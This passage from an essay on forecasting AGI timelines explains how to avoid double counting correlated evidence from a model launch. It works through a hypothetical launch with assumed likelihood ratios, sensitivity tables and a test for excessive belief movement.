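4. Take the other signals one at a time. Estimate how probable each one was under each hypothesis, given everything already counted, and multiply the odds by the ratio.
5. Record the new probability, the signals behind it and what should happen next if the forecast is right.

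The forecaster can consider the signals in any order without changing the total update, but starting with the most informative one makes the conditional likelihood ratios easier to estimate. For most of the remaining signals, the forecaster then only has to ask whether they add any information.

In the last step, the forecaster checks whether later reports repeat evidence she has already counted. When an article repeats a launch score weeks later, she finds the score in her record and leaves the probability unchanged. She also uses her list of expectations to notice when something she expected doesn't happen.

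Groups can also overlap, as the launches of Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did. The second group's ratios should then be conditional on the first group.

### The Astra launch

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% probability just before Astra's launch, then sees six signals. All the ratios in the table are assumptions, since nobody has measured them. The "ratio alone" is what she might assign to a signal if it were the only one she had seen.

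| Signal (2026) | Immediate source | Ratio alone | Probability if she multiplies these | Conditional ratio | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 scores, 3 September | ARC Prize's test | 1.5 | 39% | 1.5 | 39% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 score, 3 September | OpenAI's launch table | 1.4 | 47% | 1.15 | 43% |
| ECI value, 16 September | Benchmark scores | 1.4 | 56% | 1 | 43% |
| Statement about AGI, 3 September | Greg Brockman of OpenAI | 1.2 | 60% | 1.02 | 43% |
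| OpenAI's revenue growth, 29 September | Unnamed sources | 1.3 | 66% | 1.15 | 46% |
| Press coverage, September and October | Mostly the signals above | 1.2 | 70% | 1 | 46% |

If she treats the signals as independent, their joint ratio is 5.5 and she more than doubles her probability. If she uses the conditional ratios, it is about 2.0. The first signal alone accounts for more than half of the correct rise in her probability.

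ARC-AGI-3 comes first because an outside evaluator ran the test and the result was a large jump. The best earlier score in OpenAI's table was 30.2%, and ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. A ratio of 1.5 means, for example, that such a result by September 2026 had a 30% chance if AGI arrives by 2035 and a 20% chance if it arrives later. A much higher ratio would be hard to justify because the games have fixed rules and goals, and ARC Prize warns that they lack the complexity of the real world. The Standard and Provider Adapter scores share one entry.

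If the ARC-AGI-3 result is already known, a FrontierMath Tier 4 score this high might have a 46% chance under the first hypothesis and 40% under the second, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.15. The ratio is small because Fable 5.1 had already reached 87.8%, so a high score was not very surprising. It is still above 1 because a model that learns unfamiliar games quickly doesn't necessarily improve at everything. On LifeSciBench, a biology benchmark in OpenAI's launch table, Astra scored 60.3%, only slightly above the 59.9% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

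The ECI value has a ratio of 1 because Epoch AI calculates it from benchmark scores and because it was close to the existing trend. Epoch AI found that the leading score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, and 86 days of growth at that rate gives 165.8 by Astra's launch. Astra scored 166. After the ARC-AGI-3 result, a forecaster might have expected a value well above the trend. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model's record in mathematics did not extend to coding. A ratio slightly below 1 would therefore also be reasonable.

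Brockman told reporters that people might one day say AGI was created "about this time", and perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. He had seen the public scores and was launching a product, so he would probably have said something similar under either hypothesis. But he also knows about OpenAI's unreleased models, so his statement could add a little evidence. If the chance of such a statement is 51% under the first hypothesis and 50% under the second, the likelihood ratio is 1.02.

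Revenue gets a ratio of 1.15, which is a 69% chance divided by a 60% chance. Revenue provides some evidence that benchmarks don't, but its ratio is lower than 1.3 because the forecaster already expected a better model to sell.

News coverage gets a likelihood ratio of 1. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains the two ARC-AGI-3 scores clearly, which would help someone who had seen only the 99.9%, but it adds no evidence for someone who has read ARC Prize's post. The Live Science article repeated the same scores weeks after the launch.

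### If the ratios are wrong

The conditional ratios are guesses, so the next table varies them one at a time. The higher value for each is the ratio the signal would have on its own, except for ARC-AGI-3, where it is 2.

| Signal | Ratio used | Lower value | Result | Higher value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 41% | 2 | 54% |
| FrontierMath | 1.15 | 1 | 43% | 1.4 | 51% |
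| ECI | 1 | 0.9 | 44% | 1.4 | 55% |
| Executive's statement | 1.02 | 1 | 46% | 1.2 | 51% |
| Revenue | 1.15 | 1 | 43% | 1.3 | 50% |
| Coverage | 1 | 0.95 | 45% | 1.2 | 51% |

No single change moves the answer by more than nine points, but several errors in the same direction can move it further. A sceptical forecaster might choose 1.3, 1.05, 1, 1, 1.05 and 1, in the order of the table, and reach 38%. One more impressed by the advance might choose 1.7, 1.25, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.05 and reach 58%. A fair summary would be a probability in the mid-40s that could reasonably be ten points higher or lower.

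Guesses can produce much larger disagreements when there are more signals. López and colleagues give a second calculation for their twelve pieces of evidence about a democratic breakdown, one of which is now an incriminating memo. A researcher who gives the memo a likelihood ratio of 50 and every other piece a ratio of 5, for or against, gets a Bayes factor of 156,250. A colleague who uses 2 and 1.5 instead gets 15.2. Both treat the evidence as independent and agree on which explanation each piece favours.

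López and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the pieces of evidence on each side instead of judging their strength. This method would not suit a model launch, because the number of pieces depends on how many tests the developer lists and how many newspapers report them.

Ignoring dependence also involves guesswork. A forecaster who multiplies the six ratios in the first table assumes that every conditional ratio equals the ordinary one, which is the least plausible assumption. Counting only the first signal assumes that the other five conditional ratios are exactly 1. The cautious rules that engineers use for unknown correlations would have a similar effect.

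She can check the total by asking how far she would move if she knew exactly what Astra could do and how well it would sell. Suppose she thinks this knowledge would double her odds, taking her from 30% to 46%. Then reports about Astra's abilities and sales can't together multiply her odds by 5.5, unless some of them contain evidence about AGI that has nothing to do with Astra. One ratio for the whole advance is easier to judge than six conditional ones, and if the two totals differ greatly, she should reconsider both.

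### From rumour to sales

The signals from an advance arrive over months, and each one changes what the forecaster should expect from the next. Suppose a developer may be about to release a major advance. The chance of one is 45% if AGI arrives by 2035 and 30% if it arrives later, so learning for certain of the advance would have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise a 30% probability of AGI by 2035 to 39.1%. The forecaster never observes the advance directly, but she sees a rumour, then launch scores, a new record on an index and a jump in sales. In this example, all four are evidence about AGI only because they are evidence of the advance.

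The figures are again invented. Each row assumes that everything in the rows above it happened.

| Signal | Chance if the advance is major | Chance if it is not | Probability of AGI by 2035 if the signal appears | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour | 80% | 40% | 32.3% | 27.3% |
| High launch scores | 90% | 10% | 37.8% | 26.7% |
| Index record | 95% | 30% | 38.7% | 30.8% |
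| Jump in sales | 70% | 40% | 38.9% | 38.3% |

By the time the index comes out, the forecaster gives a new record an 89% chance. If the record appears, her estimate rises by less than one point. If it doesn't, her estimate falls by seven points, because she now has to doubt the launch scores. Weighted by their chances, the two resulting estimates average 37.8%, the same as her estimate before the index came out. If she expects a signal to raise or lower her estimate on average, she should already have changed it.

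Someone who treats all four signals as independent ends up at 46%, but no amount of evidence about this advance can justify more than 39.1%. They may never notice the mistake because each update looks small.

In the Astra example, revenue was also some evidence in its own right, so disappointing sales would have mattered more than strong ones. Before the revenue news, the forecaster's probability was 43%, and she gave strong growth a 64% chance. Strong growth raised her probability to 46%, but its absence would have lowered it to 37%. The report in December that OpenAI's sales had been flat for two months differed from what a forecaster would have expected in September, so she should have lowered her probability a little, though less if she thought customers had switched to Anthropic.

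Some departures from a trend produce no headline. On the trend Epoch AI describes, the leading ECI score should rise about seven points in six months. Between September 2024 and Astra's launch, the longest wait for a new record was 104 days, from OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the following March. If no model beat Astra for six months, that would be evidence of slower progress, but only someone who had written down the expected rise would be likely to notice.

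### New evidence that resembles an echo

A forecaster who has learned to distrust repetition may start to dismiss anything that sounds familiar, and so miss evidence that could have contradicted the claims made at launch.

Suppose a developer claims that its new model can complete programming projects that take people a month, and a forecaster raises her probability of AGI by 2035 from 30% to 39%. An outside evaluator then tests the model on new projects unseen by the developer. Given the claim, the model has a 60% chance of passing if AGI arrives by then and a 40% chance if it arrives later. A pass should move her to 49%, and a failure should return her to 30%. If she dismisses the test as more news about the same model, she stays at 39%, which is ten points too low after a pass and nine points too high after a failure.

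Suppose the model passes. Later, another developer reproduces the result with a ratio of 1.3, and companies' records of finished projects add a ratio of 1.2, each conditional on all the earlier evidence. The correct probability is now 60%. If she counts the advance only once, she stays at 39%, an error almost as large as the one in the Astra example, where double counting gave 70% instead of 46%.

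Outside evaluators can also measure things the launch table omits. Artificial Analysis found that Astra matched Fable 5.1 on its main index at about 40% of the cost per task. A forecaster who thinks AGI depends partly on cheap automated labour should count the lower cost as evidence, even if the index score was no surprise.

The same evaluator can add new evidence more than once. On 20 November 2026, two weeks after METR's report on Anthropic, METR staff published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a post about models that anyone can use. It adds evidence from METR's own capability tests, whereas the earlier report relied heavily on hidden data from inside one company. Both still depend on METR's judgement, so the November post deserves less weight than the same results from a group that had never worked with METR.

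A developer that reproduces another's result may not set a record. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, came out in September 2024 and has an ECI of 135.8. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, 130 days later. R1's ECI is 139.7, below the 142.7 that o1 had reached by then. Someone who counted only records would have ignored R1, but it was good evidence that a company outside the United States could train reasoning models soon after the first ones appeared. This mattered for forecasts because Epoch AI found that the best reasoning models went on to improve by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the best non-reasoning models.

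Evidence from real use is harder to weigh, because developers often choose who tries a model first. OpenAI's launch page quotes praise from several customers, including the legal AI company Harvey. These quotations have ratios close to 1, because OpenAI would have found someone to praise almost any model. The newsletter Latent Space also had early access, and reported on launch day that it had processed more than 20 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on practical tasks. Its writers concluded that Astra could do the work of an AI engineer, including training models and repairing whole software systems. They may have been inclined to like it, but they tested it on tasks that no benchmark in the launch table covered. Several months of records from ordinary customers would be better evidence.

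*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak signals and too little to strong ones. The study is about the strength of signals rather than repetition, but if the pattern holds for AI news, a forecaster will overreact to each of a launch's many minor signals and underreact to the rare strong one. Shrinking every update by the same proportion would then reduce the overreaction but worsen the underreaction.

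### One revision for many developments

A forecaster can collect several months of evidence and revise her timeline once, rather than at every launch. Ryan Greenblatt did this in his Redwood Research post of August 2025. At the start of that year, he gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. He lowered these to about 15% and 45%.

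He considered the year's evidence together. METR's time horizon had doubled roughly every 135 days in 2025, up from a pace of every 185 days in 2024. But he had thought much faster progress was plausible, and developers had greatly scaled up training without producing a very large jump. He also suspected that the faster doubling might reflect a single improvement when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to the earlier pace. Someone who revised their view after every model in that series could have counted the same improvement several times.

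The evidence pointed in different directions for different periods:

| Full automation of AI research | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the start of 2029 | 25% | 15% | 0.6 |
| From then until the start of 2033 | 25% | 30% | 1.2 |
| Later or never | 50% | 55% | 1.1 |

The steady progress made the middle period more likely, and the lack of a jump made the earliest period less likely. A forecaster who asked only whether the year's news favored short timelines would have missed this.

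When a reader asked whether Greenblatt was updating too much on one model, he replied that the update "isn't mostly from GPT-5" (Redwood Research, 2025). The launch had only prompted him to write up the year's changes, and he suggested that a title about 2025 as a whole might have been more accurate. The exchange shows why a revision needs a list of the evidence it covers. Without one, readers may attribute the whole revision to the latest launch and count the earlier evidence twice.

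Greenblatt also predicted a doubling time of about 170 days over the following two years, which made later news easier to judge. When METR published its 89-day estimate in January 2026, a forecaster who shared his expectation had a reason to move partly back towards earlier dates, although METR had also changed its set of tasks. However, a forecast revised once a year is out of date for much of the time. Someone who needs a current probability can update at each launch, as long as she keeps the record.

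### Checking a record of forecasts

A forecaster's past probabilities may show signs of double counting, even though nobody can yet check her AGI timeline against the right answer. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test that requires only those probabilities. It compares how much a forecaster changes her mind with how much certainty she gains.

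Movement can be measured as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For someone who updates by Bayes' rule from a sound prior, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof is short. Let p be the probability now and q the probability after the next signal, and write E for an expected value. Because a foreseeable change should already have happened, E[q] = p. Then

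expected movement = E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = E[q²] − p²

Two coin tosses illustrate the result. The probability that both will land heads starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0% and stays there, with a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, with a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

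The equality holds on average, so a single series can easily break it. The Astra example shows how misleading one can be:

| Forecaster | Movement | Fall in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the six signals as independent, 30% to 70% | 0.0294 | 0.0009 | 0.0285 |
| Uses the conditional ratios, 30% to 46% | 0.0107 | −0.0387 | 0.0494 |

The careful forecaster has more excess movement than the one who double counted, because she ended close to 50%, where uncertainty is greatest, while the other passed 50% and ended very slightly more certain than at the start.

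A longer series proves little more. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities at the start of five successive quarters are 30%, 50%, 35%, 55% and 40%. The changes are 20, 15, 20 and 15 percentage points, so the movement is 0.04 + 0.0225 + 0.04 + 0.0225, or 0.125, while her uncertainty has risen from 0.21 to 0.24. This is too little movement to show that her updating is unsound, even though it looks like overreaction followed by correction. For a single series that starts at 30%, Augenblick and Rabin's formula requires a movement of about 2.5 before anyone can reject sound updating with 95% confidence, which would take more than 60 swings of 20 points each. The formula is conservative, and they believe the true limit is much lower, but 0.125 would still be far below it.

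A single series can't show that a forecaster moves too little, because some kinds of evidence arrive in such small steps that even a perfect Bayesian would hardly move. She therefore can't use the test to check whether she has been dismissing new evidence.

Comparing a forecaster's movement with her gain in certainty becomes useful when she combines many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. On average, their forecasts showed 20% more movement than their gain in certainty justified, and those who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. They may have been double counting, but giving too little weight to the prior also produces excess movement.

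An AI forecaster can build a similar record with questions that resolve within months, such as whether a model will pass a given ECI value by the end of the year. Augenblick and Rabin advise against using their main test until total movement reaches 3. A forecast that starts at 50% and is updated until the answer is known has an expected movement of 0.25, so she would need about twelve such questions. They should concern different developments, since forecasts on twelve questions about one launch will tend to move together.

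She should also record probabilities, not just an expected date for AGI. How much an expected date should change depends on how wide the distribution is, so a change in the date alone can't show that she is overreacting. With probabilities, she can also check for repeated changes in the same direction after each launch, which are a more specific sign of double counting. If she usually raises her probability at the launch and again when the index and the articles come out, she could have predicted the later changes.
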